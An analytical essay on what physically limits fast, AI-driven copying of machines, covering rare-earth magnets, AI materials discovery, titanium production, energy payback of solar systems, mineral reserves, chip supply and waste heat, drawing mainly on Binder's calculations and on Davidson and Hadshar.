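China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. These included dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to neodymium magnets to keep them magnetised when hot. Elon Musk told investors later that month that the controls were affecting production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use. In May, China's magnet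 exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. They recovered over the following months as officials issued licences. The controls delayed robot makers but did not change what a robot could do. A company that plans to build millions of robots still has to take the risk of such delays seriously.

Ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide, are cheap and contain no rare earths. Their energy product is at most about 40 kJ/m³, because their saturation magnetisation is under 0.5 tesla. To maintain the same field, a motor needs about eleven times the volume of ferrite as of neodymium magnets, or about seven times the weight, since ferrite is less dense. If a humanoid's motors contain 2 kg of neodymium magnets, the ferrite to replace them would weigh about 14 kg, and the larger motors would also need more iron and copper.

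Some electric cars use motors without permanent magnets, in which a current creates the rotor's field. That current produces heat even when the motor stands still. A car's motor spins fast and has liquid cooling, but a robot's knee often holds a load without moving, and heat already limits how much it can hold.

AI companies say they can find a better substitute. In June 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced MagNex, a magnet without rare earths that it said its AI had helped to design in three months. Researchers at the University of Birmingham helped to make it. The company claimed large savings in cost and carbon emissions, but an engineer choosing a magnet for a robot's knee would first want to know its energy product and how much of that it keeps at 150 °C. Until an independent laboratory measures both, MagNex is evidence that AI can help find a magnetic material, but little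 evidence that this material can replace neodymium magnets.

Magnets are also hard for current AI tools to design. MatterGen was trained on crystals with at most 20 atoms in their repeating unit, and *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* found its proposals unreliable for larger units and poor for compounds rich in rare earths. The neodymium magnet, the best now in use, has 68 atoms in its repeating unit, so MatterGen would probably not have found it. Candidates are also hard to check. Iron and cobalt differ by only one electron, and Di Gianluca and colleagues calculate that the X-ray peaks showing whether the two are ordered in their samples would be at most 0.04 per cent as intense as the strongest peak.

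When iron and nickel atoms mix at random, the alloy loses its magnetisation easily. When the atoms sit in alternating layers, it becomes a permanent magnet called tetrataenite, which contains no rare earths and has a saturation magnetisation close to that of neodymium magnets. Scientists have known about tetrataenite for more than half a century, but it forms only below about 320 °C, where the atoms hardly move, and most natural examples come from meteorites that cooled over millions of years. AI doesn't need to discover this material, but someone still needs to find a way to make it within hours.

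### Titanium and the cost of making things

Titanium has needed a better process for even longer. The most common titanium alloy has a strength of about 950 MPa and a little over half the density of steel, so the rod that weighs 7.9 grams in steel would weigh 4.7 grams in titanium. Titanium is also the ninth most abundant element in the Earth's crust. Yet manufacturers use it mainly where saving weight or resisting corrosion is worth a high price, as in aircraft and medical implants.

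Titanium's price comes largely from how factories make it. Iron makers use carbon to remove oxygen from ore, but carbon combines with titanium to form a brittle carbide. Hot titanium also absorbs oxygen, and a few tenths of a per cent are enough to make it brittle. Factories therefore use a process that the metallurgist William Kroll developed in the 1930s. They turn the ore into a liquid chloride, purify it, and let it react with molten magnesium in a sealed vessel. This takes days and leaves a porous lump, which they have to clean in a vacuum, crush, press and melt, often more than once.

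Kroll expected a cheaper process to replace his. In 2000, researchers at Cambridge University showed in the laboratory that an electric current can remove oxygen directly from solid titanium oxide in a bath of molten salt. But the last traces of oxygen leave the solid slowly, which wastes much of the current. Large producers still use Kroll's process.

AI could help with problems like this, and the A-Lab's search for better reaction routes is a small example. But a few grams of powder don't show whether an electrode will wear out in a month or whether a ten-tonne batch will heat evenly. Finding out requires building larger plants.

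New materials can also reach the market quickly, as neodymium magnets did. After a conflict in Zaire in 1978 drove up the price of cobalt, which was used in the best magnets of the time, researchers in Japan and the United States looked for magnets based on iron. They found the neodymium compound in the early 1980s, and factories were selling magnets by the middle of the decade. Sumitomo could press and bake the new powder with much the same methods it already used for cobalt magnets. How quickly a new material reaches machines may therefore depend more on whether existing factories can make it than on how quickly researchers find it.

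Cheetham and Seshadri studied earlier breakthroughs, including high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, and concluded that most came from exploring known compounds. This suggests that AI may improve machines sooner by finding better uses and processes for known materials than by proposing new ones.

### What would count as success

The strongest evidence would be a material that an AI system found, that factories make in volume, and that measurably improves a machine. A magnet without rare earths could be useful in a robot motor even if it were weaker than a neodymium magnet. With an energy product of 200 kJ/m³ and a similar density, the humanoid would need about 4 kg of magnet instead of 2, which most designers could accept if the price were low and the supply secure. The magnet would also have to keep its magnetisation at 150 °C, and the motor would have to sustain its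 torque for thousands of hours.

A cheaper test could be done much sooner. Researchers could first publish a list of predicted magnets and apply the three Florida filters. Independent laboratories would then try to make 100 chosen at random from the remaining candidates and 100 chosen by experienced chemists. They would report every failure and measure the saturation magnetisation and coercivity of whatever formed. If the AI's list produced several magnets with an energy product above that of ferrite and the chemists' list produced none, that would justify using AI in the search for better motors, and work on making the magnets by the tonne could begin.

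## How energy and raw materials limit the copying of machines

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that machines will make more machines. Each copy requires energy to turn ore, sand, oil or air into metal, silicon and plastic, and other machines have to supply that energy. However good the designs are, the speed of copying depends on how much energy it takes to make a machine and how quickly a power system can supply it.

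### The least energy that makes a kilogram of metal

Iron ore consists mostly of iron bound to oxygen, and an ironworks has to separate the two. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning raw feedstock into a given material, which chemists call the Gibbs free energy of synthesis and which can more plainly be called the thermodynamic floor. Splitting 160 grams of iron oxide takes at least 742 kilojoules and yields 112 grams of iron, so the floor for iron is 6.6 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. Aluminium binds oxygen more tightly, and its floor is 29 MJ/kg.

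Embodied energy is the energy that industry actually uses to make a material or product from raw resources. An aluminium smelter uses about 15 kilowatt-hours (54 MJ) of electricity per kilogram of aluminium and also burns some carbon. World best practice for iron and aluminium uses within about a factor of two of the thermodynamic minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that. Much of the excess escapes as heat. Recovering more of it requires extra equipment, which takes energy to build, so the plant that wastes the least energy isn't always the one that copies itself fastest.

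The theoretical minimum energy needed to make copper is below zero, because burning off the sulphur in the ore releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. In practice, producing a kilogram takes about 37 MJ, mainly because miners have to dig up and crush around 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Better ways of finding and sorting ore could reduce the energy needed, but poorer ore will increase it.

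Better processes can at most halve the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel or aluminium. A designer who wants to speed up the copying of machines can gain much more by using less metal.

### How payback time caps growth

The energy payback time of a power system is how long it runs before it has produced the energy used to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, so that it pays back in ten days. If its owner spends all the electricity on making more panels, each panel adds a tenth of a panel per day. In general, a power system with payback time T can grow at a rate λ of at most

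λ ≤ 1/T.

The doubling time is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69T. The example panels double in seven days instead of ten because the new ones start to supply energy for making more before the old ones have returned the energy used to make them.

Today's solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. An economy that ran on them could not double in less than eight months, even if it used all its electricity to build more solar farms. If it used a tenth of its electricity for this, doubling would take almost seven years.

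### An economy that copies itself with present methods

Industry depends on its own output for more than energy. Steel mills contain steel, and machine tools cut the parts of other machine tools. Binder accounts for these needs with the US government's input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points.

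Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and power, wears out 5 cents of equipment, and needs 60 cents' worth of machines and buildings. That leaves 45 cents for new capacity. If robots do all the work and nobody consumes anything, capacity grows at 0.45/0.60, or 0.75 a year, and doubles in eleven months. If the robots add 3 cents to the equipment needed per dollar of output, doubling takes only about two weeks longer.

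With real data, the calculation also has to find the mix of industries that grows fastest, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann solved. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of essays, gives a maximum growth rate of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, which would double output in 15 months, and 0.79 if they run day and night, which would double it in ten and a half. According to Binder, the robots and chips that replace workers make up so little of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost wouldn't change the growth rate much.

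People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces equipment that wears out. An automated economy could reinvest far more because it can also manufacture its workers. If it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

This is the best-supported estimate of copying speed because the 2017 tables describe methods that people have used at full scale. But it extends the tables well beyond their usual use. Leontief's steel projection covered five years in an economy whose industries kept roughly their old proportions, while the fastest-growing mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than any real economy has had. The tables also assume that an industry ten times as large needs ten times as much of everything, which may overstate what factories would need and understate what mines would need.

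### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow at the maximum rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to a faster-growing mix across 71 industries, while holding people's consumption at its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it starts out small compared with what growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because it is already a large part of the economy and new power plants need a lot of equipment.

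At present working hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and 1.9 more to double again. Running day and night shortens these times to 2.4 and 1.4 years. Realistic building times of several months per plant raise the first doubling time back to about four years. The number of robots reaches about 20 million around the fourth year.

In a simpler model in the same essay, this delay depends little on how much people invest. If investors put 13 per cent of national output into a self-copying industry, it matches the rest of the economy after about five years, compared with about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent. The difference is small because an industry that grows by copying itself needs only a few extra doublings to make up for a much smaller start. But the model assumes that the industry can copy itself at full speed from the beginning, however small it is.

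### A solar system that has to last one year

In Binder's calculations, energy is already the slowest part of the economy to copy, but only by a small margin. Oil and gas producers need 41 days of output to replace their own equipment, counting everything their suppliers use. Machine-tool makers need 29 days and steel mills 18. If present solar farms replaced fossil fuels, the power sector would need about 19 months to replace its own equipment. These figures assume that factories run day and night and have removed the equipment that only human workers need. Such an economy would double every seven months on fossil fuels and every 17 months on solar power.

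Binder therefore asked how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to make it if it only had to last a year. The panel in his design is a plastic film that robots unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that can absorb nearly all the usable light in a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. They account for only 7 per cent of the panel's embodied energy. The plastic sheets account for nearly half, and thin coatings that keep out moisture account for most of the rest.

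Each square metre of panel takes 4.08 MJ to make. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panel turns a quarter of that into electricity, and dust, heat and wiring reduce the result by a fifth, to 40 watts. The payback time of the panel alone is

4,080,000 J ÷ 40 W = 102,000 seconds, or about 1.2 days.

Cables that collect the current, and converters that raise its voltage, add 1.94 MJ per square metre. The payback time becomes 1.7 days.

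For power at night, the design uses batteries that turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. The ore costs almost nothing, but the first charge takes three electrons per iron atom and later cycles return only two. The energy of the third electron is never recovered, and it makes up more than a third of the battery's embodied energy. The batteries also return only about 55 per cent of the energy used to charge them, so the system needs about a third more panels.

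Moving the power takes even more. Per watt delivered, a line 1,000 km long contains about 16 grams of metal, mostly steel towers and aluminium wire, while the panels weigh less than 4 grams. Payback times in days are:

| Transmission distance | Without storage | With storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
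| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

Batteries slow growth when power travels a short distance and speed it up when power travels a long one. Without batteries, a power line has to carry all its energy during the day. Because losses grow with the square of the current, the line then needs about 2.5 times as much conductor to deliver the same average power with the same losses.

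With storage and 1,000 km of transmission, electrical equipment accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 10.4 days, so a better solar cell would help much less than building factories close to the panels. Even if better chemistry brought every process to its thermodynamic minimum (last column), the 1,000 km system would recover the energy used to build it only three times as fast.

### Adding the factories

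Building the factories that make the panels, wires and batteries also takes energy. An aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year takes about 2.6 terajoules (TJ, a million MJ) to build. In that year it produces 810 tonnes of aluminium with an embodied energy of 62 TJ. Its break-even time, when the embodied energy of the aluminium it has produced equals the energy used to build it, is about 16 days. The energy used to build a cell hardly matters if the cell works for years, but it matters a lot in an economy that doubles every two weeks, because most cells there have worked for only a few weeks.

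Let T_i be the number of days of the power system's output that step i uses directly, and b_i the break-even time of the plant that carries it out. When the economy grows at a rate λ, the number of plants has to grow at the same rate. This takes an extra λb_i of energy for each unit that passes through the plants, so the step costs T_i(1 + λb_i) days. Binder added up 36 such steps for the system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission. The sum of the T_i is 10.4 days, and the sum of T_i·b_i is 154 days squared. The payback time with factories is therefore

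T = 10.4 + 154λ.

Since λ can be no larger than 1/T, the fastest growth satisfies

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1.

The solution is λ ≈ 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. At that growth rate, the factories raise the payback time from 10.4 to 18.7 days. Aluminium cells make up almost a third of the 154, followed by the plants that make transmission towers and silicon switches.

Delays also slow growth. When the system grows at rate λ, energy that a factory spends τ days before the first power arrives counts as e^(λτ) times as much, because the owners could have used it for growth in the meantime. Most steps take a few hours, but refining copper with an electric current takes a week, and a panel that robots lay at sunset produces nothing until morning. A new plant takes two or three weeks to build, or up to five if it has to heat up slowly so that its lining doesn't crack. At λ = 0.044 per day, the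 energy used to build a plant over 20 days counts as about 1.6 times its actual amount. With all these delays, the doubling time becomes 16 days. If each step between mine and site also delays materials by up to twelve days, the four versions of the system that Binder compared double in between ten days and a month.

The factories are only designs, and Binder used Anthropic's Claude to estimate how much each one weighs. To check the result, he repeated the calculation with as much equipment per unit of output as today's factories have, and the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days. That is still very short, so the result depends much less on his light factories than on the thin panels.

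### What happens if the assumptions fail

Some of the technology doesn't exist in a usable form. Perovskite cells like those in the design have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody has made square kilometres of them, and perovskites break down in damp and heat. The battery catalyst has run for hundreds of hours, but a year of continuous operation is 8,760 hours.

Short lifetimes matter less than one might expect, because a system that doubles in two weeks consists mostly of new parts. Suppose every part of the grid wore out after L days. The growth equation then becomes

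λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1 − e^(−λL).

If the grid lasts 60 days, the doubling time stays near 13 days. It rises to about 16 days if the grid lasts 30 days, and to 38 if it lasts 15. A grid that lasted less than 10.4 days could never produce enough energy to replace itself. So the panels and batteries need to survive for only a month or two, which is much easier than a year. But once growth stopped, a grid that lasted 30 days would use more than a third of its output to replace itself.

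A weaker assumption is that all the energy goes into copying the power system. An economy also has to make robots, chips and trucks, and people may want some electricity. If only a share φ of the output goes into new power systems and the factories that build them, φ replaces the 1 on the right-hand side of the original equation:

| Share of output that goes into copying | Doubling time |
|---|---|
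| 100% | 13 days |
| 50% | 21 days |
| 25% | 37 days |
| 10% | 81 days |

Binder's figures are therefore upper bounds on growth, not forecasts. They show that the energy needed to build a power system doesn't rule out doubling in weeks, though something else might.

The size of the first complete system could be one such obstacle. A single aluminium cell of this kind draws about 1.4 megawatts, and the design needs at least one plant for each of 36 steps, as well as the mines that feed them. If the smallest complete system were a gigawatt, it would need about 14 doublings to match the 18 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts) the world now uses. At 16 days each, the doublings would take about seven and a half months, after people or robots had built the first gigawatt more slowly.

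### How the estimates compare

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that copying would at first take about a year. One calculation uses the output of American manufacturers, who produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital, so the capital could copy itself in roughly two years. Factories that run day and night under better direction would be faster. The other calculation uses the time a humanoid robot takes to earn back its price. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months, but building new factories in a hurry makes the copies much more expensive.

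The agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factory output and capital. Davidson and Hadshar also hedge more than their headline suggests, putting the first doubling times at about a year in one place and at "a few years" in another. They note that the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

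| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, present technology directed by AI | about 1 year |
| Binder, present methods, fully automated | about 1 year |
| Binder, the same economy without fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Binder, factories without equipment for human workers, on fossil fuels | 7 months |
| Binder, factories without equipment for human workers, on present solar farms | 17 months |
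| Binder, one-year solar system, present factories | 32 days |
| Binder, one-year solar system, light factories, with delays | 16 days |
| Davidson and Hadshar, fastest possible | days or weeks |

For the long run, Davidson and Hadshar rely on evidence from organisms and Binder relies on chemistry, so their agreement is stronger evidence here. Binder's bound also excludes the most extreme result of Davidson and Hadshar's experience curves, which gave doubling times of hours or less. Even if every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to produce, and the system needed no storage, transmission or factories, it would still take 22 hours to double, including the remaining delays, chiefly the wait for sunrise.

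### Elements that run short

Fast copying would soon use up the known deposits of some elements. A reserve is the amount that mining companies could extract profitably now. The table compares reserves with what Binder's solar system needs at three sizes, in millions of tonnes.

| Element | For 18 TW (present world use) | For 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
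| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 |

The perovskites contain caesium and iodine, and reserves of both run out at 60 to 70 TW. A system that doubled every 16 days would reach that limit about a month after it matched present world energy use. Seawater contains far more iodine than the system could use, but extracting it costs more. Caesium is harder to replace, though other perovskites may work without it.

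The rate of mining is a tighter limit than the size of the reserves. Producers extract roughly 30,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so even the 18 TW system would use about fifty years of current production. Mines, brine wells and chemical plants would have to grow much faster than the rest of the economy before solar capacity could double every few weeks. The same limit applies to any material that industry now makes in small amounts.

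Among fuels, Binder expects only oil to run short, once the economy has grown severalfold. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels so far, and companies could recover about 1.5 trillion more. He estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels. Coal and gas would last much longer, and factories can turn them into liquid fuel, but burning them on that scale would heat the climate disastrously. An economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

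Metals from poorer ore cost more, but mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of economic output, so Binder expects even large cost increases to slow growth only slightly. Copper is the main concern. Mined ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Below about 0.1 per cent, most copper atoms are inside ordinary rock minerals instead of separate grains, and extracting them would take perhaps a hundred times as much energy or more. Aluminium can replace copper in most wires and motors, which then become somewhat larger.

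One commenter on Binder's calculations worked out that producing today's amounts of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy. This would be unnecessary, because most gold goes into jewellery and vaults, and the solar design contains neither metal. Electronics use a few hundred tonnes of gold a year. The gold already above ground could supply that for centuries, but it would last less than a year if that use doubled ten times. Manufacturers would have to find substitutes by then, as they have already done by using copper in many chip connections.

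### Chips and other complicated machines

Power systems and metals are easier to analyse than machines with thousands of parts. Binder thinks that vehicles, robots and chips could be the slower part, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

Another commenter argued that advanced chips were the most likely bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder, who posts on the forum as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

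His reply is convincing on cost but weak on time. The tables show how many dollars of equipment a chip factory buys, and by that measure chip production can be copied quickly. They leave out that one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that its suppliers took decades to learn how to make the mirrors. More spending may not shorten that time much. Older kinds of chip are easier to make in quantity, so an economy might avoid the problem by using more of them, along with more electricity.

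How much the supply of chips limits the copying of robots depends on how many chips each robot needs. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an estimate that could be a hundred times too high or too low. At that rate, a server with eight advanced chips runs about 30 robots, so 100 million robots need about 27 million chips. If the AI systems needed a thousand times as much computing, they would need 27 billion chips. Writing as djbinder, he accepts that this would slow growth considerably, but he expects the cost of running a given AI system to keep falling.

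Rare-earth magnets are the other obvious candidate for a bottleneck, and robot makers already depend on one country for them. Davidson and Hadshar argue more generally that a single type of equipment would hold back everything else if it improved slowly and had no substitute.

### Whether people would let it happen

An economy grows at its maximum rate only if its owners reinvest most of its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, ignoring construction delays, energy output would still double in under six years if people invested only a fifth of total output. Investing more than about 70 per cent wouldn't speed up growth, because the machine-tool and metal industries would already be expanding as fast as they could. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals.

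He gives a similar answer on regulation. A state that banned robots would lose the factories to a neighbour that allowed them. If an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Even an agreement between the United States and China would have to bind everyone else. He also discussed on a Forethought podcast why competition undermines restraint.

The argument works best for things that many countries can make, such as steel and solar panels. A country that defects still needs chips, magnets and machine tools, and the few countries that make the best ones can refuse to sell them. Building the entire supply chain alone would take years, so a small group of governments could delay growth for a long time without worldwide agreement.

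Binder also replies to the objection that robots may not learn every job. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers replaced by robots elsewhere could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people. That holds if most people can learn the remaining task, but growth would stop much sooner if the task were maintaining lithography machines.

These replies concern what could happen under favourable conditions. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post about Binder's work, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder shows such growth to be possible but thinks the work shows "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, since the tables and energy balances do not cover whether anyone will build robots good enough to replace workers, or whether voters will accept the results.

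### Land and waste heat

Fast growth on Earth also can't last long. Covering all the land with Binder's panels would yield about 6,000 TW, which is about 330 times present use, or between eight and nine doublings. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that limit in under nine years, and one whose energy use doubled every 16 days would reach it in less than five months. The 10¹⁴ robots that Davidson and Hadshar imagine would need 10,000 TW, more than the land could supply, so some of the panels would have to float on the sea.

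Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Murphy calculates what this does to the temperature. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. If machines release another p watts per square metre, the temperature T at which the planet sheds all this heat satisfies

240 + p = σT⁴,

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, a constant of nature. Greenhouse gases make the surface about 33 degrees warmer than that. With no waste heat the result is 288 K, or 15 °C, close to the real average. If p were as large as the absorbed sunlight, the surface would be at about 63 °C.

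Human energy use now releases about 0.035 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and after about 13 doublings this would equal the heat the Earth receives from sunlight. At the growth rate in Murphy's example, 2.3 per cent a year, which is roughly the trend of the past century, that would take about 400 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take 13 years. Problems would start much earlier, because after only five doublings waste heat would equal the imbalance of about 1 watt per square metre that now drives climate change.

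Murphy says such limits apply to any energy technology. The waste-heat limit is firm for nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise stay in the fuel. Solar panels use sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway, so they add heat only if they are darker than what they cover. On a bright desert, which may reflect a third of the light, panels can add about 50 watts of heat for every 40 watts of electricity. On dark soil they add much less. Solar power on well-chosen sites therefore loosens the waste-heat limit, but land still runs out after eight or nine doublings.

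### Measurements that would narrow the range

The solar bound is the easiest part to test. A company could print a hectare of the film, lay it outdoors with a row of the iron batteries, and record how the film's output changes over three months. It would also add up all the energy used to make the film and batteries. If the system delivered that much energy within a few weeks, energy would no longer be a good reason to expect slow copying. If the film failed after ten days, or needed ten times the material, the doubling time would be closer to months.

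Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, with human workers and equipment from suppliers all over the world. An automated economy that doubled every year would have to build every kind of plant about as fast, including those that make chips and bearings. The clearest test would be to have a group of robot-run factories build a second group of the same size, and to record what they bought from outside. If each copy took less time and needed fewer outside purchases than the last, forecasts of doubling within a year would be much more credible. If a few parts kept arriving late from the same suppliers, those parts would show where growth would stall.
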